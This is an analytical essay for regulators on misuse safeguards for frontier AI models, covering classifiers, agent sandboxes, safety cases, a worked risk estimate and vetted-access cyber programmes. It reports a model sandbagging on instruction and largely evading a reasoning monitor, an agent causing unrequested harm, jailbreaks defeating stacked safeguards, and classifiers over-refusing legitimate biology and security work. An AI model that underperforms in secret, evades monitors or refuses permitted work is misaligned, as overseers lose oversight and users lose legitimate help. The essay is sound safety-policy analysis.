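Companies that handle secrets may not want an AI developer to keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse. The arrangement should work well when a bank wants to catch a dishonest employee. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker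 would then control the human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retained, which leaves very little for slower monitoring to examine. A regulator should ask how the developer checked that those customers were trustworthy.

### Fine-tuning, agents and stolen weights

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Ansari distinguishes protections inside the weights from those outside them. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training, but it does not remove a separate classifier, a rate limit or the developer's power to suspend the account. A probe is an intermediate case, because it reads internal signals that fine-tuning may change.

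A developer can prohibit fine-tuning of its most dangerous models, or it can allow fine-tuning but inspect the training data, test the altered model before anyone uses it and keep the outside classifiers running. A ban would hurt customers with specialised needs, such as a hospital that wants a model trained on its own records. For most of these models, inspection and retesting seem a reasonable first choice, with a ban if the altered models keep failing the tests.

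AI agents need further safeguards because they can do harm that no user asked for, as they did at Hugging Face. Action permissions are rules, enforced by ordinary software, about which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting other systems. All four providers in Ansari's comparison offer action permissions, but only OpenAI offers a ready-made sandbox for agents, while the others mostly leave customers to build their own. The developer can also monitor the agent's written reasoning and shut the agent down if something looks wrong. But that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so a regulator should treat monitoring as an addition to isolation and permissions, which limit the agent regardless of what it writes.

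None of these measures protects the public from a stolen copy of the model, which runs outside the developer's control. To prevent theft, a developer can encrypt the weights, limit how many employees can reach them, restrict how much data can leave its servers and watch for intruders. These controls slow research, because staff need permission for work that used to be easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. The median score for risk treatment, which includes security against theft and safeguards against misuse, was 21%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual security may be better or worse.

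Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. The copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic has strengthened its measures against distillation in Fable 5.1, partly by restricting how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Some customers will have to change their software as a result, but that is a minor inconvenience if the alternative is an unprotected copy of a model that can assist with weapons.

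### Why biology is easier to filter than cybersecurity

In biology, the most dangerous requests are rare and fairly distinct. People asking about a blood test or revising for an exam do not need instructions for making a pathogen, so a good classifier can block those instructions without affecting them. Professionals' legitimate requests are much harder to distinguish from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

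When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology requests. In August the company announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. The model still doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that this makes it unusable for professional biology research. The 0.05% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much safeguards disrupt legitimate use of a more dangerous model, because a classifier with broad rules can interrupt almost every biologist.

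When the biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model called Opus 5 answers instead. This reduces the harm from mistaken blocks, because an honest user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But an attacker may also get some help, so the weaker model has to be safe enough for the requests it receives.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both want to find flaws in a program, and both may want to show that a flaw can be exploited. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with a different response for each. The prohibited requests are mostly those that Anthropic thinks would help attackers far more than defenders.

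Even a better classifier can't tell attackers from defenders when their requests are identical. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request for code that exploits a certain flaw, and 950 of them are defenders. A filter that blocks half the attackers will also block half the defenders, or 475 people. The developer can do better only if it knows something about who is asking, which is the main argument for vetted access in cybersecurity.

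Safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) reports that security researchers complained about Fable 5's restrictions soon after Anthropic released the model in June. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that the model refused even to read a blog post if it was related to cybersecurity. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code could be enough to trigger the restrictions. These are anecdotes from the first few days, but they concern the people who would use the model to repair software.

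After the jailbreak that led to American export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault. That figure covers only this technique, not all harmful cyber requests. A drawback of the stricter safeguards is that some routine coding and debugging tasks would go to an older model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

Anthropic has since loosened the cyber safeguards. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though it still can't write code to exploit them. Anthropic therefore accepted some extra risk to achieve the reduction. The decision seems reasonable, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. But defenders also use exploits to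 learn which flaws are urgent, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt work such as validating exploits or analysing malware.

For biology, a regulator should accept a broad filter at first and narrow it as the classifier improves, because one missed request could contribute to a pandemic. For most cybercrime, a narrower filter with close monitoring is better, since the damage is usually limited and defenders need the same abilities. The exception is a model that can break into well-defended critical systems on its own. An attack might be over before a monitor detected it, so the developer should block that ability for the general public, even though some defenders will lose access to it.

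### Matching safeguards to threats

These combinations are for hosted models, and the regulator still has to check that they bring the risk below the limit. Almost none of them would work if the developer published the model's weights.

| Threat | Most useful safeguards | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual or impulsive user | Refusal training, simple filters, account suspension | Occasional false refusals | Persistent users may find a published jailbreak |
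| Novice seeking a biological or chemical weapon | Classifier that reads the whole exchange, with later monitoring | Blocks some legitimate biology | One missed answer may be enough |
| Fraudster working at high volume | Rate limits, monitoring across accounts, suspension | Less privacy; delays for heavy users | The offender can move to another developer |
| Skilled hacker | Narrow classifier for exploits, monitoring across conversations, human review | Interrupts defenders | Attack and defence can look identical |
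| State-backed group | Weight security, monitoring across accounts, human review | Slower research; less privacy | No safeguard is dependable alone |
| Customer who fine-tunes the model to remove refusals | Inspection of training data, retesting, separate classifiers | Fewer specialised models | Tests may miss the change |
| Agent that does harm nobody asked for | Action permissions, sandbox, monitoring of reasoning, shutdown | Slower and less useful agents | Flaws in the sandbox |

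## Testing whether the safeguards lower risk enough

Even with good safeguards, the developer has to show before releasing a model that the remaining risk is below the limit, and the regulator has to be able to check the developer's reasoning. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case applies only to the use it describes, so one written for a chatbot with its filters on does not cover the same model with its filters off, or a stolen copy. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but a safety case for those products would not have covered the test in which the incident happened.

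*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't help an attacker enough to matter. If tests show that the model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to make a control case instead, arguing that the safeguards prevent attackers from using it. For agents that might do harm nobody asked for, Stelling and colleagues mention a third argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

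### From a requirement to an estimate of risk

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a plan for testing safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the argument for a hypothetical developer. Between them they give a developer these steps:

1. State the requirement: who might misuse the model, what harm they could do and how much risk may remain.
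2. Describe the safeguards and which users they apply to.
3. Measure the effort needed to defeat them. A red team, people who play the part of attackers, tries to get the forbidden help and records how long it takes.
4. Convert that effort into risk, by estimating how many real attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would do.
5. Keep checking after release, because attackers will find methods that the red team missed.

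The requirement has to be specific enough that the safeguards could fail it. "The filter blocks most harmful requests" is too vague. Clymer and colleagues start with the claim that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a particular large-scale harm above a set threshold, then break it into smaller, testable claims. One is that the developer will notice rising risk and act before the risk crosses the threshold. They allow a month for this, but call the figure an arbitrary placeholder for however long a cautious developer expects to need.

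The hardest step is converting the effort needed to get past the safeguards into an estimate of risk. Suppose a red team needs 200 hours to get all the help that an attacker would want with a pathogen. If the developer thinks 45 out of 50 groups would give up before then, it will estimate that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. But there is hardly any data on when attackers give up, so a developer that wants to release its model can easily choose a number that supports release.

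Measuring effort is still better than counting blocked requests. If a filter misses 1% of requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each try is independent. But one answer may not be much use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated help, tailored to their own problems, at several steps, so the company worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of protection. A safety case should count an attempt as stopped only if the attacker fails to get enough help overall.

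### A worked example

For a weapon that kills many people, the calculation is:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × share not stopped × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × deaths per success

Suppose that 50 groups a year seriously attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 0.5% with it. Without safeguards, the model adds 50 × 0.004 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. In most years nobody dies, but about once every five years an attack succeeds that would have failed without the model.

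If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the model adds 200 deaths a year. If the limit is 10 deaths a year, the safeguards have to stop 99.5% of attempts, so that one in 200 gets through instead of one in 10.

No single safeguard is likely to be that good, so developers use several. Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, and the model would add two deaths a year. But a jailbreak that defeats one layer often helps against the next. Suppose the second layer misses half of the attempts that get past the first, and the third misses half of those that get past the second. Then 2.5% of attempts get through and the model adds 50 deaths a year, five times the limit. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each could still miss only 10% of attempts when tested alone.

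Developers can try to make safeguards fail more independently of one another. For this reason, OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests. Testers can check whether this works by collecting the attacks that beat one safeguard and running them against the others.

All the inputs are uncertain, but some matter more than others. Each row below changes one input, keeps the others at their starting values, and assumes the safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts. The ranges are made up, like the rest of the example.

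| Input | Starting value | Range | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 10 to 250 | 2 to 50 |
| Success rate with the model | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1% | 2.5 to 22.5 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Share of attempts stopped | 99.5% | 99.9% to 90% | 2 to 200 |

The expected number of deaths depends most on the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. If the developer is wrong by 1% about the number of attempts, the result changes by 1%. But if it believes the safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts and they really stop 98.5%, the expected number of deaths triples. The number of deaths per successful attempt can matter nearly as much because the range of estimates is so wide, but testing the safeguards won't narrow that range.

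Because the formula uses averages, it can also understate the risk that remains. Suppose five of the 50 groups are skilled, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The other 45 are novices with no chance alone and about a 0.2% chance with the model. The averages and the 2,000 deaths without safeguards are the same as before. But if the safeguards stop all the novices and none of the skilled groups, they stop 90% of attempts and still leave 1,000 deaths a year, not the 200 the formula gives. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate estimate for each kind of attacker, since people who can defeat a filter are often also skilled enough to use what they get.

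### How much testing 99.5% would take

To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 200 gets through, testers would need to make about 600 independent attempts without success. If each took 200 hours, the testing would take 120,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 people. Even then, 600 variations on one jailbreak would be much weaker evidence than 600 attempts based on different ideas.

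Automated attackers make large tests more practical. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also let its attackers see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. Real attackers can't see these, so a failed attack is more reassuring. But an automated attacker can still miss a trick that a person would think of.

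A developer can also do less testing if it limits how long a failure lasts. In the example, if attackers were equally active all year, a published jailbreak that let every attacker through would use up the year's limit of 10 deaths in less than two days. At that rate, a month's delay in fixing it would cause about 167 deaths. The real figure would be lower because most attackers would not learn of the jailbreak at once, but a month is still a long time to allow for a model this dangerous.

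### What companies have promised to prove

Companies' published safety policies contain little of this reasoning. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations from the policy and their reasons. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that matched the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

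The top score for deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, was 40%, and no company had proved that its measures were sufficient. This is partly because companies did poorly on the first step of the safety case, which is defining how much risk they would tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on that step, and a company can't prove that a safeguard is sufficient without saying what it has to achieve.

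The scoring involved judgement. Even before a model exists, a policy can say what its filter will have to achieve. Stelling and colleagues want each policy to pair a measure of danger with a measure of control. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the policy might require its safeguards to withstand a red team for a stated number of hours. If the safeguards can't meet that standard, the company should pause.

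### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after its public warning of August 7, 2026. OpenAI's long argument for the release is the best public example of how a developer justifies releasing a model it considers this dangerous.

The argument begins with two ways the model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could get its help with an attack, or the model could attack something without permission. For misuse, OpenAI considered three catastrophes:

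- an attack on widely used software that spreads by itself
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

It assessed whole campaigns, because a user can spread harmless-looking requests over many sessions and accounts. It also considered attackers who take over a trusted customer's account.

The safeguards have several layers. The model refuses harmful requests, and classifiers check its internal activity and its answers. A second AI system reviews suspicious cases and can block the response. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals, and OpenAI can suspend them. To guard against the model acting without permission, another monitor reads its reasoning and actions and can stop the work.

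The main evidence is as follows:

| Test | Result for GPT-6 Astra | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, against the model alone | Refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI designed the prompts to beat earlier models |
| Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing, against the model and its safeguards | No qualifying exploits on a set of real browser flaws | Covers only known attacks |
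| Automated search for new jailbreaks | Found some that produced help with exploits; OpenAI then added protections | Others may remain |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | No jailbreak that met the criteria for severity | Weaker jailbreaks might not count |
| Decoy targets that the model could attack instead of doing its task | No attempts, against 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol | The model may recognise a test |

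This is a lot of evidence that the safeguards improved. Ordinary users also get very little help with exploits. Under the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under the looser settings for approved defenders.

But much of the evidence compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, which may not be a good standard because the predecessor was less dangerous. In the jailbreak test, the share of attacks that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier rate. If each attack that gets through can do more than five times as much harm as before, the total risk has still gone up. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so an increase of that size is quite possible for some attackers.

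The 8.5% is the share that got past the model alone, since the test left out the classifiers and monitors. To stop 99.5% overall, as in the invented pathogen example, those layers would have to stop about 94% of what the model let through. OpenAI tested the layers together using known jailbreaks and a search for new ones, but those tests can't reliably show how often the safeguards would fail against a determined attacker. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work on many different requests, and it aims to make them hard to find.

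The second danger, that the model acts without permission, is harder to test. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on questions and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught this in fewer than 11% of cases. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to underperform in secret, the company probably could not reliably catch it. This affects the rest of the safety case, because most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model could, in principle, have behaved better than it would elsewhere.

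A monitor that saw both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack on a decoy, and the researchers found no sign that the model could hide long and complicated reasoning. But the monitor in the released product runs while the model acts instead of approving each action first, so the model can do some harm before the monitor stops it. For some requests, the monitor can't connect the steps of a task or pause the task automatically. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

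In its published argument, OpenAI concludes from these results that the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't estimate how many serious attacks will still succeed or how many would be acceptable. The full reasoning is in an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders used to make the decision. OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of the report from the public, since it could help attackers, but that doesn't justify keeping it from a regulator.

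From the public evidence, a regulator could be fairly confident that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards stop casual users and many moderately skilled ones, but could not tell whether they keep the risk from a state-backed group below any particular limit. Limiting the most advanced cyber work to a few testers at first reduces the risk, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not consider the safeguards precise enough to open that work to everyone.

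### A missing layer in GPT-6.2 Astra

An outside test of the next model shows why the regulator should look at each layer. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. All the versions with the full safeguards blocked every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

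SecureBio also tested a version with the biology classifiers off, leaving only the model's own training as a safeguard. Earlier models had refused every request in this test, but the new one refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, but a user could apply the same method to the dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

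A test of the finished product would have given the same result, 100% blocked, before and after the repair. The difference would have appeared only when someone got past the classifiers. To use invented figures again, if the classifiers miss 10% of attempts and the model refuses 90% of those, 1% of all attempts get through. If the model refuses only 2.1% of those, almost 10% get through. The classifiers may also be turned off for some approved customers, which could leave the model's own refusals as the main protection.

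The episode also shows the risk of reusing a safety case. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by less than three months, so a regulator might reasonably have assumed that a protection in the older model would still work in the newer one. At a minimum, a developer should retest every layer of safeguards in each new version, even if it is no more capable than the last.

SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access, and the company released the model four days later. That was enough time to find and fix this fault, but probably not enough to rule out others.

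### Who has to prove what

Evidence about rare disasters is nearly always unclear, so whether a model is released can depend on who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the model stays unreleased if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but is released if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

The strongest reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the logs and the red-team results, and it decides how much testing to pay for. A regulator who had to prove a model dangerous would depend on evidence from a company that benefits from finding no danger. The developer also earns the revenue, so it seems fair for it to pay for the tests.

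The main worry is that nobody can prove a model poses no danger. A regulator who distrusts AI could always ask for one more test, and a small company might not be able to afford even the first few. The rule would also delay medicines and leave software unrepaired, and nobody would have to justify those harms.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of AI research. METR would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's own report. It agreed because of further evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important area of research. A strict regulator would therefore have blocked a model that was safe in this respect, and some of the evidence for its safety would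 never have existed. But METR could have run its tests before the release, so Anthropic should have supplied stronger evidence sooner.

The burden of proof should depend on what the first tests show. A regulator that wants to restrict a model with no known dangerous capability should have to give a reason. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough. In return, the regulator should say beforehand what evidence it will accept and how quickly it will respond. This would prevent the regulator from asking for more tests indefinitely, and the developer would know what to budget for.

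### How certain the regulator should be

A safety case's risk estimate may be wrong because the whole argument behind it is wrong. In the worked example, suppose the developer calculates that its safeguards leave two expected deaths a year. If there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something that makes the safeguards useless, that chance alone adds 20 expected deaths a year, twice the limit. More of the same testing won't help much, because the mistake would be in the developer's assumptions. An independent reviewer who starts from different assumptions is more likely to find it.

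Fast detection can make up for some uncertainty. If the developer found and fixed the failure within a month, the same 1% chance would add fewer than two deaths. This only works if the developer notices the failure. It might see a jailbreak that people discuss online, but a competent group that found one would keep it secret.

For irreversible harm, such as a pandemic, the regulator should ask for 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, and should be suspicious of any result that depends on one untested assumption. For some models, no developer could meet this standard with a public release. For fraud and most ordinary hacking, a best estimate below the limit is enough.

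A regulator should be suspicious of a reported residual risk of 9.7 deaths a year when the limit is 10. The regulator would learn more from seeing how wrong each input would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit.

### Who does the checking

Companies still do most of the checking themselves, and independent checks inside the companies are also rare. Seven of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on the use of internal auditors. Even with several layers of review, reviewers who all report to the same chief executive can easily miss the same problems.

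Outside testers have different weaknesses, because the developer usually chooses them, decides what they can see and sets the schedule. Britain's AISI is a government body, but when it examined how easily monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, it did not have time to complete its tests of the model working as an agent. AISI ran the later Zero Energy test with the safeguards off, so that test provides no evidence that they work.

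Outside evaluators' access has improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their private information METR could publish. Because the exercise examined companies as a whole and was not tied to any release, it could find dangers in models that the public had never seen, but it could not settle whether a particular product was ready for release.

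Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

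These are real improvements, because people inside a company can see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a system card. But the limits on scope and timing matter more than they may seem to. An evaluator who may examine only the model's reasoning can't report that the filters are weak. A critical report published a month after release comes too late to affect the decision to release, though it can still embarrass the company.

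Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish and is there because Anthropic invited it. METR also works with another leading developer, so a mistake in its methods could affect the checks on both companies.

A regulator could use these arrangements without relying on them. It should read the developer's full safety case and the evaluators' reports, both unredacted, before the release. It should choose at least one tester itself and pay that tester from a fund that all developers pay into, so that the tester doesn't lose work by finding a problem. Proposed laws would give such auditors a formal role. Until one passes, the regulator can at least refuse to count a test as independent if the developer could have blocked the result from being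 published.

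## Limiting a model to vetted users

If the safeguards leave too much risk for a public release, the regulator can still let some people use the model. Under vetted access, the developer checks who a user is and why they want the model, then loosens the safeguards for the work it has approved. Vetted access is most necessary in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often send identical requests.

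In the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests for an exploit, 950 of them from defenders, a filter that blocks half gives the code to 475 defenders and 25 attackers. Suppose a check on identity and purpose approves 80% of the defenders and 4% of the attackers. Then 760 defenders and two attackers get the code. To let through only two attackers, a filter would have to block 96% of requests, and only 38 defenders would get the code.

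The approval rates are invented, but vetting has this advantage whenever honest users can prove who they are much more easily than attackers can. However, the two attackers who pass the check face few other safeguards.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos Preview. It began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added 150 more, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security professionals.

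Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced this arrangement in October with a single programme of three tiers. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised attacks on systems; writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
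| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also evidence of genuine testing work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

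Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data.

### Checking identity and purpose

A user's identity is easier to check than their intentions. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks don't establish what the user plans to do with an exploit.

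For Red Team Access, Anthropic looks for signs of genuine testing work. A company's own red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A security firm can qualify through a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry. Even so, a foreign intelligence service could probably meet these conditions by setting up a front company and waiting until it qualified.

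Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, devices the organisation controls and a login method that resists phishing. Because an attestation is only the applicant's word, a regulator should inspect a sample of approved organisations, particularly in the higher tiers.

Some honest organisations will fail vetting for reasons they can't change. One such reason, listed in an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, is the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these organisations are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes.

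### Which capabilities each tier unlocks

The access that vetted users get varies widely by tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 tasks. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards.

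On tasks like these, someone who gets into the Red Team tier has an unprotected model. Almost all the remaining protection comes from vetting and later monitoring, so a regulator should concentrate its checks there. Mistakenly approving someone for Defense Access matters much less.

Developers can also build a separate model for vetted users. Users in the highest tiers of OpenAI's programme could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for cybersecurity, as Slavina reports in *Advanced cybersecurity workflows unlocked in top Trusted Access tiers for OpenAI clients*. If only the vetted version has the extra training, jailbreaking the public model can't give an attacker the capabilities that training added. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a good enough jailbreak of the public version could give an attacker every capability that vetted users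 have. A separate model costs more to train and test, but it seems worth considering when the public filters are weak.

### Logging, withdrawal and appeals

Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It exempts organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without data retention. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic admits only these exempt organisations, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated warnings that the programme normally requires. They may be highly trustworthy, but a regulator should be reluctant to let the same customer have both the loosest safeguards and the least monitoring.

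Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation has more users than its tier allows, all of its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console automatically lose access until it removes some users.

The developer should be able to suspend an account at once, because a hacker with access to the model can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. But a false alarm could badly hurt a hospital that loses access while fighting off an intruder, so a person should review each suspension within hours.

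A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, preferably with better evidence. This helps someone who sent the wrong document but does little for someone Anthropic misjudged, because Anthropic also decides the second application. A regulator should require written reasons, with secret intelligence removed if necessary, and an appeal to someone outside the developer.

### OpenAI's programme and the gap in biology

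OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added further tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports OpenAI's reasoning that risk depends on who uses a model and how, as well as on what the model can do.

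Individuals can verify themselves, and a company can apply for its whole team. The company explains on the application form how it plans to use the access, and OpenAI's terms make those answers part of its contract with the customer. This should make it easier for OpenAI to act against a customer who lied, but it won't deter a criminal who applied under a false name.

Judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on exploit-writing tasks, the difference between public and vetted access is as large at OpenAI as at Anthropic.

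Vetted-access programmes serve biologists less well. Anthropic's cyber programme keeps biology safeguards on in every tier, so a vaccine company that passes all the cyber checks still gets no help with growing a virus. Some vetted users of Mythos 5.1, and perhaps some approved OpenAI customers, get looser biology safeguards. A full biology programme would need different evidence from a cyber one. The applicant could show that a biosafety committee has approved the project, and the developer could unlock help with only the pathogens and methods that the project needs. The standard of proof should also be higher, because the possible harm is much greater.

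### What the vetted users have found and fixed

By June, Anthropic's vetted partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The Hacker News reports that by October the figure had passed 33,000, out of about 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing and another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic thinks this is an undercount because only some partners had supplied data.

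VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The record listed only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, about 0.6%. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the record. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

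These numbers understate what the programme has achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without appearing in the record. But VulnCheck is right about open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers who have to read every report. Anthropic (2026) concedes in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

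A regulator who approves vetted access because it helps defenders should count how many flaws get fixed. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for AI to find and patch more flaws, but a project may have a greater need for a person to check the patches. A developer that sends thousands of reports to volunteers should help pay people to check the patches.

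Counts of flaws also don't measure abuse. Developers should publish how many applicants they accept and reject, how many accounts they suspend and how many cases of misuse they confirm. Without those figures, a regulator can't tell whether a programme is free of abuse or the developer is failing to detect it.

### The November hold on general release

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of such a capable cyber model, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked much legitimate work. By November, it had decided that the next models needed better filters.

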